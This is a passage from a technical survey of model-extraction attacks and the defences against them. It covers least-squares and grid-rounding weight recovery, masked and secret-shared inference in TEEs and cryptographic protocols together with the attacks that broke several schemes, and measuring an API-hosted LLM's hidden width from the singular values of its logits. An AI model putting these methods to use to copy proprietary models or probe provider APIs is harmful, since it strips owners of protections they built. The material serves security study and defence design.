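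If the true component is 0.02, truncation doubles the typical error, from 0.01 to 0.02. Ridge regression with its best setting, λ = 0.0025, reduces the error only to about 0.009. The best λ is σ² divided by the square of the true component, which the observer doesn't know. Testing on held-out recordings helps little with this choice, because weak directions hardly affect those outputs.

Both methods reduce noise, but they no longer guarantee that the error averages zero. This is often worthwhile for someone who wants a working copy. If the goal is to recover the true weights, it would be better to record inputs that vary more along the weak directions, or to shrink the estimate towards a related public model instead of zero.

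Input errors add about nη² to each diagonal entry of XᵀX, so they bias the recovered weights much as a ridge penalty would. Adding a ridge penalty λ as well makes the bias worse.

### Rounding the answer to a known grid

Digital hardware stores weights with limited precision, so each weight can take only certain values. If an estimate is off by less than half the gap between adjacent values, rounding it to the nearest one recovers the true weight exactly.

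Suppose an 8-bit layer stores its weights as integer multiples of a step, and its largest weight, 0.1, equals 127 steps. Half a step is then about 0.0004. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights. If half a step equals five standard deviations of a normally distributed error, rounding gets about ten of them wrong. At six standard deviations, the expected number falls to 0.03. To reach six, the observer needs a typical error of about 0.000066 per weight. With σ = 0.001 and inputs that have standard deviation 0.1 in every direction, this takes about 23,000 pairs.

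Rounding can correct the error along a weak direction if that direction involves many weights. An error of 0.01 spread evenly over 4,096 weights changes each weight by only 0.01/√4,096, or about 0.00016. If errors along the weak direction are typically this size and other errors are negligible, rounding recovers every weight exactly for about 99% of neurons. The same error concentrated in one or two weights would be far too large for rounding to correct.

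Floating-point values are spaced more closely near zero. The Beam model's 8-bit version stores most of its linear-layer weights as E4M3 numbers, with one fixed scale for each output channel. If the largest weight in a channel is 0.1 and is stored as 448, an estimate of a weight near 0.02 can be off by about 0.0009 and still round to the correct value, but an estimate of one near 0.001 can be off by only about 0.00006. An observer will therefore usually recover the large weights exactly before the small ones.

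BF16 weights also lie on a grid, although a finer one. Near 0.02, half a step is about 0.00006. If the layer stores its outputs in BF16, the outputs lie between 1 and 2, and the inputs have standard deviation 1 in every direction, about 49,000 input-output pairs would reduce the error to a sixth of that half-step. Exact recovery is therefore possible for some unquantized models, though weights very close to zero would take many more pairs.

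The observer has to know the grid or infer it. If a channel's scale is unknown, the observer can search for a value that puts all of the channel's estimated weights close to grid points. A normalization scale merged into the weights moves them off the layer's grid, but the observer can avoid this by recording the inputs after normalization.

After rounding the weights, the observer can test them strictly on a few new input-output pairs. The copy's outputs should differ from the recorded ones only by the layer's own rounding. A wrong weight will usually cause larger differences on inputs that use it.

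### Integers and finite fields

Some layers cause no rounding error before their final output. When an 8-bit layer with 4,096 inputs multiplies integers between −127 and 127, the sum of the products can't exceed about 66 million, which fits in a 32-bit integer. An observer who reads these sums before the hardware rounds them has exact equations for the weights.

The condition number then no longer limits the accuracy. Multiplying the nearly dependent inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) by 1,000 gives (1,000, 1,000) and (1,000, 1,001). A neuron with weights (2, 3) outputs 5,000 and 5,003. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₂ = 3 exactly, and then w₁ = 2. The observer has to solve the equations in exact integers or fractions, because ordinary floating-point software would reintroduce rounding errors.

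Many secure inference protocols use a finite field, in which only a number's remainder after division by a prime p matters. Take p = 11 and the equations 2w₁ + w₂ = 7 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 8. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives 3w₁ = 6. In this field, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. So w₁ is 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the first equation then gives w₂ = 3. A finite field has no small singular values, so the inputs determine the weights exactly if they have full rank and otherwise leave some weights undetermined.

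Noise makes the weights much harder to recover in a finite field than with ordinary numbers. Least squares can average out the errors with ordinary numbers, but it fails in a finite field because sums wrap around and their original size is lost. Solving equations with small random errors modulo a large number is called learning with errors, and modern encryption schemes rely on its difficulty.

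## Masked and secret-shared activations

Noise slows the regression, but a mask, which is a secret random vector, can stop it completely. The protected system adds the mask to an activation and later removes its effect. Each activation needs a new mask, and new masks take enough resources that designers have looked for shortcuts.

### Why a fresh mask defeats least squares

Suppose a TEE computes y = wx modulo 11 and adds a random mask to the output. The secret weight is 2 and the input is 3, so the true output is 6. If the mask is 9, the observer sees (6 + 9) mod 11 = 4. This result fits a weight of 2 with a mask of 9, but also a weight of 5 with a mask of 0, or a weight of 0 with a mask of 4. Every possible weight fits with exactly one mask, and all eleven masks are equally likely, so the observation doesn't favour any weight. More observations don't help, because each one has a new unknown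 mask.

Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. The masks must be secret, uniformly distributed over all the remainders, and independent of each other and of the activations. If the TEE added the same mask s to every output, the observer would see Wx + (b + s), which is a layer with a different bias, and least squares would recover W exactly.

Systems that use one-time pads round weights and activations to integers and compute modulo a large prime. The rounding can reduce accuracy. Floating-point numbers avoid that rounding, but no distribution is uniform over all real numbers, so a floating-point mask is only very strong noise. If the observer sees a layer's exact inputs, with standard deviation 1, and its outputs with masks of standard deviation 1,000 added, about a trillion input-output pairs would reduce the error in the estimated weights to 0.001. A larger mask protects better but leaves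 fewer digits for the activation. Near 1,000, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart.

In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) use floating-point masks to hide users' prompts from a cloud provider that already knows the weights. They bound the error that masking leaves behind and choose the noise level so that the language model's answers keep their quality. Their attack reconstructed prompts from unmasked activations with almost 80% accuracy, but with masks it did little better than guessing common tokens.

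### Mask, offload and restore

TEE systems mostly mask the input to a layer that the GPU computes. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* credits this design to Slalom, a 2019 system by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh. The TEE adds a mask m to the activation x and sends the sum to the GPU. The GPU multiplies it by the layer's weights W and returns W(x + m) = Wx + Wm. The TEE then subtracts Wm to get Wx.

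For example, take the weights (2, 3) and the activation (1, 2), again modulo 11. The true output is 8. The TEE adds the mask (5, 10) and sends (6, 1). The GPU computes 2 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 15 and returns 4. The mask contributes 2 × 5 + 3 × 10 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11. Subtracting 7 from 4 gives −3, which is 8 modulo 11.

The subtraction works only because the layer is linear. ReLU is not linear. With ordinary numbers, ReLU(−2 + 5) is 3, but ReLU(−2) + ReLU(5) is 5. The TEE therefore computes the nonlinearities itself.

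For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the TEE does 8,192 additions and subtractions, while the GPU does nearly 17 million multiplications. But the TEE also needs Wm, which takes another 17 million multiplications for every new mask, so masking saves the TEE work only if someone has calculated Wm beforehand.

A system that hides the weights can't give the GPU the true W. TransLinkGuard, a scheme for language models, instead gives it matrices whose rows or columns are in a secret order. The TEE puts certain activations into the matching order, and the mask stops an observer from working out that order by comparing the activations before and after the reordering. *MirageNet* (2026) also combines secret orderings with one-time pads on selected activations. While the GPU works, it fetches precomputed terms for removing the pads. The pads are secure only if it uses each one once.

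Keeping the whole mask inside the TEE is hard. Zhou and colleagues point out that *ShadowNet* exposes part of its mask-related information to the GPU to make the offloaded computation efficient.

### Permutations and scaling

Shuffling an activation's entries or multiplying them by a secret number gives weaker protection. If the outputs are always shuffled by the same permutation matrix P, the observer sees Py = PWx + Pb, and least squares returns the true weights and biases with the rows in a different order. A fixed shuffle of the inputs reorders the columns of the recovered weight matrix instead. If the TEE multiplies every output by 5, the observer recovers 5W and 5b.

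A copy of a ReLU network with its neurons reordered or positively rescaled can be as useful as the original, because these changes don't affect the network's outputs if the next layer's weights are adjusted to compensate.

Choosing a new scale factor on every run adds little protection because the factor cancels when the observer divides one output by another. If two neurons' scaled outputs are 6 and 2, the first neuron's true output is three times the second's, which gives a linear equation in their weights. For a layer with no biases and linearly independent columns in W, one more run than usual is generally enough to recover W up to a single overall factor. An attack by Li, Wang and colleagues showed that reshuffling the activations on every run can also fail.

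In a TEE system, an attacker may not need activations, because the GPU holds the disguised weights. Scaling or reordering weight vectors doesn't change their directions. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared these directions with those in the public model from which the private one came. They report recovering the private weights with over 98% accuracy across four language models and five disguises. The attack needs the public model, so it wouldn't work on a model that a company had trained from scratch and never released.

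### Masks built from a small fixed set

A TEE can avoid most of the cost of new masks by storing K random vectors n₁, …, n_K together with their effects Wn₁, …, Wn_K. For each activation it draws new random coefficients and computes

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

Wm = α₁Wn₁ + … + α_K Wn_K

The masks practically never repeat, but they all lie in the same K-dimensional space. Suppose activations have two entries and every mask is a multiple of (1, 2). Twice a mask's first entry minus its second is always zero, so an observer who computes this combination from a masked activation gets the same value as from the true activation. In general, K stored masks leave d − K independent linear combinations of a d-entry activation's entries unprotected.

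Linear algebra can identify the space from enough samples of the masks. The rank of the samples rises with each new one until it stops at K, which reveals the number of vectors the TEE stores. Abhishek Saini, Haolin Jiang and Hang Liu describe this weakness in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, published in February 2026. They tested the attack on a simulated version of TransLinkGuard with ten stored masks. Identifying the space let them cancel the masks and read the secret order of the weights. The attack always succeeded with ten samples and always failed with fewer.

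The table gives the time their single-threaded program took to recover the secret order in one layer.

| Model | Entries in the masked activation | Minutes for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 |

At that speed, recovering the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected model. Unlike the attack in *Game of Arrows*, this one doesn't need a related public model.

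The attack needs a powerful attacker who knows the protocol and can choose the activations that enter the TEE's masking step. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who follows the protocol and so can't choose them. Saini and colleagues don't list TransLinkGuard among the systems that explicitly store a fixed set of masks, but they argue that it would need one to run large models at a reasonable speed. Their attack depends on that fixed set, so it would fail if TransLinkGuard used a truly new mask each time.

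*SOTER* and another system, TSQP, do store a fixed set of ten vectors, but they use it to catch a GPU that returns false results. The TEE mixes test inputs, whose correct outputs it knows, into the real activations. It builds these tests from the stored vectors, so the tests too share a ten-dimensional space. In simulations with normally distributed activations, an attacker who watched enough traffic could tell the tests from the real data, answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else. This defeats the check on the GPU but doesn't by itself reveal any weights.

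Saini and colleagues tried having the TEE combine a random subset of the stored masks each time, and also tried storing more masks. Neither change prevented the attack, because the masks still lay in a space of limited dimension. Storing more only increased the attack time, in proportion to K. The shortcut saves memory only because it leaves most directions unmasked. To cover all 14,336 directions in LLaMA-3 8B, the TEE would need 14,336 stored masks for each layer, which together with their effects would take up about 1.06 GB, compared with 224 MB for the weight matrix itself.

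The more promising repair Saini and colleagues discuss is for a trusted server to send the device single-use masks with their effects already calculated. For LLaMA-3 8B, I estimate that this would take about 2.4 MB per token, or 1.2 GB for a 500-token answer. If the TEE and the server generated the masks from a shared secret seed, the server would send only the effects, reducing the total to around 260 MB. The device would still need a constant connection, which removes one of the main reasons for running a model locally. A system could also watch for suspicious queries, but they note that this would leave the underlying flaw in place. They consider it an open problem to find the effect of a new mask without a full matrix multiplication.

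Masks on weights can have the same weakness. *Game of Arrows* proposes ArrowCloak, a defence that adds masks to weight vectors to change their directions. But *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* found that these masks share a low-dimensional space, which the singular values of the disguised weights reveal. Without querying the protected model, the attack removed that space and exposed enough of the original directions to match them with a public model.

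### Shared activations and a client that cheats

Secure inference protocols mask activations without a TEE. The company keeps its weights on a server, the client keeps its data, and they split each activation into two shares. For example, an activation of 8 might become 10 for the client and 9 for the server, because 10 + 9 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. Either share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, so the client can't use its shares for regression.

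In a common design, the server computes linear layers on activations under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it. The client and server then compute each nonlinearity together. Many of these protocols assume a semi-honest client, one that follows the protocol but may study everything it receives.

A client that breaks the rules can change an activation it can't see. If it adds 5 to its share, the hidden value also rises by 5, and the server doesn't notice because the share looks as random as before. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that such shifts can cancel a network's nonlinearities. Suppose the hidden input to a ReLU is −2, which would normally become 0. The client adds 5, the ReLU passes 3 through unchanged, and the client then subtracts 5 from its share of the result, so the next layer receives −2.

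Without the ReLUs, the network's outputs give linear equations in its weights. Removing every ReLU at once would leave only the product of all the matrices, but the client can tell the layers apart by shifting the values entering and leaving each one.

The *Muse* attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that sees only a network's inputs and outputs. According to Lehmkuhl and colleagues, it recovers the weights exactly, and the number of queries it needs depends on the number of parameters, not on the network's depth. The attack assumes that the protocol splits activations into additive shares and does not check the client. Chen and Fan add that the server must return the network's final scores. They estimate that the attack needs one query per n_c parameters, where n_c is presumably the number of classes, since each answer would then give one equation per class.

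Chen and Fan's own attack, *SEEK*, described earlier, works when the server returns only the predicted class. They report fewer than 50 queries per parameter for ResNet-18 and an average error below 0.03%, with about 0.0007% for the biases. Because *SEEK* extracts each layer separately, errors don't build up with depth. It recovers the last layer's weights and biases only up to a shift shared by all classes, as in the attacks on softmax outputs.

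The total number of queries is less practical. At 45.8 queries for each of 11.7 million parameters, copying ResNet-18 takes about 536 million runs, or 17 years at one second per run. Several clients could work on different layers at once, but a server could easily notice that much traffic. If the server returned scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the *Muse* rate would imply only about 12,000 queries. Returning only labels gives a company a lot of protection, even though it doesn't fix the protocol.

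According to Chen and Fan, shuffling the activations before each joint computation would make *SEEK* harder only by a constant factor. They suggest protocols that run the whole network without returning to the client between layers, so the client would have nothing to shift.

### Authenticated shares

The *Muse* protocol instead makes the client prove that it hasn't changed its shares. The server chooses a secret number μ. For each hidden value v, the parties hold shares of both v and a tag, μv. If the client shifts v by δ, it must also shift the tag by μδ, but it doesn't know μ.

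For example, if μ = 4 and v = 8, the tag is 32, or 10 modulo 11. If the client adds 5 to its share of v, the value becomes 2 modulo 11 and its tag should be 8. The tag is still 10, so the server detects the change and stops. With a modulus of 11, a client could guess the right correction one time in eleven, but with a 44-bit prime its chance would be roughly one in 18 trillion.

Calculating the tags takes extra work. The online phase of *Muse*, which runs once the client's input is known, was 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of Delphi, a similar semi-honest protocol, and used 1.4 times as much communication. Most of the extra work comes in an earlier preparation phase, where Lehmkuhl and colleagues report 20 times as much communication. In *SIMC 2.0*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) estimate that *Muse* needs at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi.

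Later protocols quickly reduced this overhead. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) redesigned the nonlinear layers, which had caused almost all of the communication. It used 23 to 29 times less communication than *Muse* and ran up to 11.4 times faster. *SIMC 2.0* was another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than *SIMC* on several image networks. Part of the gain came from using a resource-intensive encrypted circuit only to find each activation's sign, and a lighter method for the multiplication that completes the ReLU.

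Tags still roughly double the work in the linear layers, because the server has to compute both Wv and μWv. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) avoids most of this extra work by encrypting complex numbers, with the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part, so that one multiplication by W handles both.

Fang and colleagues also found a way for *SIMC* to leak activations. It computes ReLUs with garbled circuits, which are encrypted programs that two parties can run without revealing their inputs to each other. If an engineer saved time by reusing the same garbled circuit for many inputs, the client could learn the true values before and after each ReLU. The client would then know the inputs and outputs of the linear layers between ReLUs and could recover their weights with ordinary least squares. In a test on the fully connected layer of a seven-layer image network, the mean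 squared error of the recovered parameters stayed below 0.0001. That allows a typical error of up to 0.01 per weight, which could be large for small weights. *SIMC*'s security proof doesn't cover reusing circuits, so the leak is more a warning to engineers than a break of the published protocol.

### What each defence costs

The following measurements come from different networks and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of the prices.

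| Defence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New masks, with effects computed in the TEE | LLaMA-3 8B, eight prompts at once (Saini and colleagues) | 0.5 tokens a second, compared with 18.6 using stored masks |
| Floating-point masks | Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B (Batan Arachchige and colleagues) | Nearly twice as fast as running the whole model in the TEE |
| Authenticated shares, *SIMC* | Seven-layer image network (Fang and colleagues) | 34.5 seconds and 2,244 MB online |
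| Authenticated shares, *CRISP* | The same network | 22.4 seconds and 136 MB online |

New masks need not be as bad as they look in the first row. To find a mask's effect, the TEE has to multiply the mask by W, which is as much work as multiplying the activation by W. A TEE with time for that could run the layer itself, without a mask. New masks are therefore worthwhile only if a server calculates their effects or the TEE does so while idle. *SpliTEE* does the latter, using a bank of noise that is prepared in advance and used once.

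Even then, the gain over shielding whole blocks can be modest. For *SpliTEE*, it is about a factor of two. ArrowCloak reduced overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with shielding the whole model, but an attack has since broken it. The TEE's side of the exchange takes much of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, the GPU's multiplication took about 0.23 milliseconds, while applying and undoing the disguise took 1.7 milliseconds for scaling, 8.1 for a permutation and 8.4 for a sparse mask. A permutation protects less than a mask, despite taking nearly as long.

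Shielding whole blocks is therefore often the simpler choice on servers, where newer TEEs have many gigabytes of memory and speed is the main limit. It is harder on phones because Arm's TrustZone typically has 16 to 64 MB, too little to hold even one 224 MB matrix from LLaMA-3 8B at once. Authenticated shares avoid the memory problem because the weights never leave the company's server, and the client needs no special hardware. But they take over 20 seconds for one small image, which is too slow for most uses, and a language model would have to repeat a much larger computation for every token.

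## Finding the hidden width from the singular values of outputs

A company that sells access to a language model normally returns only scores for the possible next tokens, not activations, so an observer has no inputs to use in a regression. The observer can still use the scores to find how many numbers enter the layer that produces them, because a linear layer can't add directions of variation that its input lacks.

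In a language model, that layer is the final projection. It multiplies the last hidden vector, whose length h is the hidden width, by an m-by-h matrix W. This gives one score, or logit, for each of the m tokens in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, h is 4,096 and m is 32,000.

### The rank of the outputs

Suppose the observer sends n prompts and records all m logits for each. Let the columns of H be the n hidden vectors and the columns of Q the n logit vectors, so Q = WH. Carlini and colleagues' method relies on two facts about Q.

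- The rank of Q is at most h. Every column of Q is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so the columns of Q lie in a space of at most h dimensions.
- If W and H both have rank h, the rank of Q is exactly h. The columns of H then span every possible hidden vector, so the columns of Q span everything that W can output. That space has h dimensions because W has rank h.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai et al., 2017) used the same bound to argue that narrow models can't fully represent natural language. In 2024, two groups independently used it to measure the undisclosed widths of models.

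For example, let W have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that h = 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. Four prompts give:

| Hidden vector (unseen) | Logits (observed) |
|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3, 2, 5, 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 0 |

The first two outputs are linearly independent. The third is five times the first minus seven times the second, and the fourth is the first minus the second. The singular values of Q are 9, 3, 0 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the hidden width is 2. Further prompts would only produce more linear combinations of the first two outputs.

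Most commercial interfaces return logprobs, which are the logits minus a constant shared by all tokens in a given run. Yang and colleagues prove that this constant can change the rank by at most one. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, remove the constant by subtracting each output's mean from its entries. The first output above becomes (0.25, −0.75, 2.25, −1.75) from either logits or logprobs.

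The observer can normally use any set of more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, because the matching rows of W almost always still have rank h. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) makes the related point that, for a single output, the log ratios between h tokens' probabilities and a reference probability are normally enough to determine the hidden vector up to a linear map.

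### Looking for the drop

Rounding turns the zero singular values into small positive numbers, so the observer has to decide which ones count. Carlini and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Choose n larger than the model's likely width.
2. Send n random prompts and record the outputs.
3. Compute the singular values of Q and sort them from largest to smallest.
4. Divide each singular value by the next one, and take the position of the largest ratio as the width.

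If rounding changed the singular values in the example to 9, 3, 0.004 and 0.001, the ratios between consecutive values would be 3, 750 and 4. The largest ratio is between the second and third values, so the estimated hidden width is still 2.

An observer who collects too few outputs sees no drop in the singular values. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, every singular value was substantial until the number of queries passed 2,048. After that, the number of large singular values stopped growing. Finlayson and colleagues found that it is enough to collect about 1,000 more outputs than the model's width.

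We can estimate the size of the drop. Independent errors with standard deviation σ in an m-by-n matrix produce singular values of up to about σ(√m + √n). Suppose the observer records 10,000 outputs from a model with LLaMA 7B's width and vocabulary, and the logits have a standard deviation of 2. If the variation were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, each would have a singular value of about 560. Logits between 8 and 16 stored in BF16 have rounding errors with a standard deviation of about 0.018, which produce singular values of up to about 5. The drop would be roughly a hundredfold, but the noise would hide any true direction with a singular value below about 1% of the average.

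More outputs make the drop clearer. With 40,000 outputs, the true singular values would double, while the largest ones from noise would grow by only 36%.

### Results on open models

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six models of known width.

| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
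| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The reported uncertainty in the hidden width is one for the GPT-2 and Pythia models and two for the LLaMA models. An error of one hardly matters, because designers choose round numbers and an observer who measures 2,047 would guess 2,048.

For Pythia-1.4B, 2,048 singular values were above the rounding error, but the largest ratio between consecutive values was between the 2,047th and 2,048th. One true direction must therefore be much weaker than the others. LayerNorm could cause this, because its outputs span the last dimension only through the learned shift. If the shift is small, that dimension is weak. But Pythia-6.9B also uses LayerNorm, and its measured width was correct.

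The width estimate was far off only for GPT-2 Small, because that model's final hidden vectors effectively span only 757 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues checked this directly on 10,000 queries. At 64-bit precision, the vectors spanned all 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions were far weaker than the rest, so the method had correctly measured the numerical rank.

Quantizing LLaMA 7B's weights to 8 or 4 bits changed neither the width the method found nor the number of queries it needed. This is expected, because a quantized W still has h columns, so the bound on the rank still holds exactly. Only rounding after the multiplication can make the drop in the singular values less sharp.

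### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

The same outputs can show which normalization comes just before the final projection. LayerNorm's outputs lie on one hyperplane, as explained earlier, but they span h dimensions if the learned shift moves that hyperplane off the origin. Subtracting their average makes the hyperplane pass through the origin, which reduces the span to h − 1 dimensions.

For example, the vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0) lie on a line but span two dimensions. Subtracting their average, (2, 1), gives (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), which span only one dimension.

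The observer can't see the hidden vectors to subtract their average, but subtracting the average output has the same effect because the projection is linear. The observer averages each token's value across all the runs, whereas removing the logprob constant uses the average within each output. If the number of significant singular values falls by one after the subtraction, the model uses LayerNorm, and if it stays the same, the model probably uses RMSNorm.

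Carlini and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, and on LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. The test always worked at 32-bit precision. At lower precision, they had to subtract the average output instead of a single output, which their first version had used. Computing that average at low precision before switching to 64 bits for the singular values also helped. The test found LayerNorm in OpenAI's ada and babbage too. They couldn't try it on GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted that model's data for security reasons.

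A bias on the logits adds the same vector to every output and can raise the rank to h + 1, but it should not confuse the test because subtracting the average also removes the bias. The test correctly showed no fall in rank for Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model with both RMSNorm and biases.

Both normalizations also fix the length of the vector before the learned scale and shift. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that this puts a model's outputs on a high-dimensional ellipse. The fixed length doesn't affect the width measurement.

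### The width of gpt-3.5-turbo

In their 2024 paper, Finlayson and colleagues first tested their version of the method on Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024. They used a different one-token prompt for each output, and the singular values dropped at exactly the right position for every model. They then collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, rebuilding each one from many restricted queries. The singular values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

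They nevertheless estimated the width to be 4,096. They argued that widths are traditionally powers of two and that faulty outputs could only raise the count. For example, if 504 outputs were corrupted, a model of width 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

That would mean about one output in twelve was corrupted, which seems like a lot. The interface did behave oddly, returning one of several slightly different answers to the same query. But the argument from powers of two is weak, because LLaMA models also come in widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the measured drop without any corrupted outputs. I therefore treat 4,096 as a plausible guess and "about 4,600 or less" as the measurement.

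Carlini and colleagues measured two other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed that their numbers were right but asked them not to publish them.

Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably uses around 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known transformers of width 4,096 have about that many. The model's total could be much higher if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Width is only a rough guide to size even for other models. LLaMA 65B is only twice as wide as LLaMA 7B but has about nine times as many parameters, because it also has more layers.

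### Detecting changes to a model

Two models of the same width almost never produce outputs that span the same space. An observer can therefore test whether an output came from a particular model by checking whether it is a linear combination of that model's recorded outputs. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on training checkpoints of Pythia-70m. An output from one checkpoint lay in that checkpoint's space but not in the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it.

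The space spanned by the outputs also helps customers notice when a provider changes a model. If the outputs change but still lie in the same space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained other layers while leaving the final projection the same. If the space changes too, the final projection has changed.

A LoRA update to the projection changes only part of the output space. Finlayson and colleagues suggest detecting such an update by factorizing outputs from before and after it, but leave an efficient algorithm to future work. Counting dimensions may be enough, because after a rank-k update the old and new outputs together span at most h + k dimensions, whereas full retraining could raise the total to 2h. If a provider switches models while someone is measuring the width, the result will be too high because it will include dimensions from both models.

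### When the count misleads

The rank of Q can't exceed the number of outputs per run. An image classifier with 1,000 classes might have 2,048 features entering its last layer. Its logits have rank at most 1,000, so the singular values show no drop, and the observer learns only that the width is at least 1,000. Language models that work with bytes instead of tokens have the same limitation because they have only about 256 possible outputs. Finlayson and colleagues list several of these models among the architectures that would block the method.

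A provider could create the same situation by limiting how many logits anyone can learn for one prompt. Carlini and colleagues point out that the provider would have to track queries across all its customers, since one person can open many accounts.

A nonlinearity after the projection can also raise the rank. Yang and colleagues designed a model that computes several probability distributions, each from its own hidden vector, and averages them. The logarithm of a sum isn't linear, so the logprobs can have a rank far above h. Averaging the hidden vectors before the projection would not raise the rank above h. They designed the model to improve predictions, and it lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of text prediction, to 54.44, from 57.3 for the same kind of network without the averaging.

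Carlini and colleagues suggest a defence along these lines, which splits the final projection into two layers with a nonlinearity between them. Hiding the width completely would require the activation between them to be wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last matrix would then need over a billion weights, compared with 131 million in LLaMA 7B's projection. If the activation were narrower, the observer would measure its width instead of h.

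Prompts that are too similar make the count too low. If W has rank h, the rank of Q equals the rank of H, so unused directions in the hidden vectors are also missing from the outputs. A thousand rewordings of one question may produce hidden vectors with very small components in many directions. The observer can guard against this by adding other kinds of text and checking that the count doesn't rise.

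Providers can also add artificial dimensions. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 entries wide by appending columns to W and random entries to each hidden vector. The new columns were orthogonal to the old ones, small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged, and large enough for their singular values to look real.

An observer might detect the artificial dimensions by sending the same prompt many times. If the random numbers change each time, the differences between the outputs span only the 256 artificial dimensions, and subtracting 256 from the apparent width of 1,024 gives the true width. The provider could prevent this by calculating the random numbers from the prompt, so that repeated prompts give the same output. Making a model look narrower would be harder, because the provider would have to remove real dimensions from the outputs.

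### Narrow layers inside a block

The bound applies to any linear layer, so an observer can look for a narrow layer inside a block by recording the block's outputs. Suppose a block shrinks its activation to 64 numbers and a final linear layer expands them to 512. The outputs span at most 64 dimensions, or 65 if the final layer has a bias, and the singular values beyond that number are close to zero. In a convolutional block, each position in the image supplies an output vector with one entry per channel, so a few images may be enough to find the width.

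If several linear layers follow one another, the rank is at most the width of the narrowest. As described earlier, a ReLU after the expansion can raise the rank again, so the method reliably finds a narrow layer only when everything between it and the recording point is linear.

This method also can't measure a hidden layer that is wider than the output. In a transformer of width 4,096, a feed-forward block's outputs span at most 4,096 dimensions, however wide its hidden layer is.

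Skip connections can also hide the width unless the observer can subtract the activation they carry, which may span every dimension by itself. The summed output of parallel narrow layers can span every dimension too. In LLaMA 7B, each attention head's contribution is a linear function of 128 numbers, so it spans at most 128 dimensions across inputs. The block adds the contributions of 32 heads, which together can span all 4,096 dimensions.

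A drop after the kth singular value doesn't prove that a layer of width k exists. A wider layer can have low-rank weights, or the recorded inputs may vary in only a few directions.

### Low rank over whole sequences

Language models also have a looser kind of low-rank structure that involves whole sequences of tokens. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a matrix with a row for each opening piece of text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the token's logit after the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They used up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, with 50 likely tokens for each continuation.

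The width of the final projection doesn't limit the rank of this matrix. Suppose a model has a hidden width of 1, so each text produces one hidden number. With two continuations, the hidden numbers might be 1 and 0 after the first opening, and 0 and 1 after the second. The two rows are then independent, so the matrix has rank 2. With more openings and continuations, the rank could grow further.

In trained models, however, the singular values of this matrix fall steadily, with no sudden drop to reveal a width. The i-th is roughly proportional to 1/i^α, where α is usually slightly above 1/2 and is 0.536 for the open model OLMo-7B. If α stays above 1/2 as the matrix grows, a fixed number of dimensions can capture any given share (below 100%) of the sum of squares. If α is below 1/2, the number needed grows with the matrix.

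An untrained version of OLMo-1B had an α of 0.374. The low-rank structure therefore comes from training, and it appears early. The drop at the hidden width, by contrast, comes from the architecture, so it exists before training.

Golowich and colleagues used the low-rank structure to generate text. They approximated a prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated prompts, including nonsense made by shuffling tokens. They predicted each next token by applying the same weights to those prompts' logits. Over 15 tokens, these predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint.

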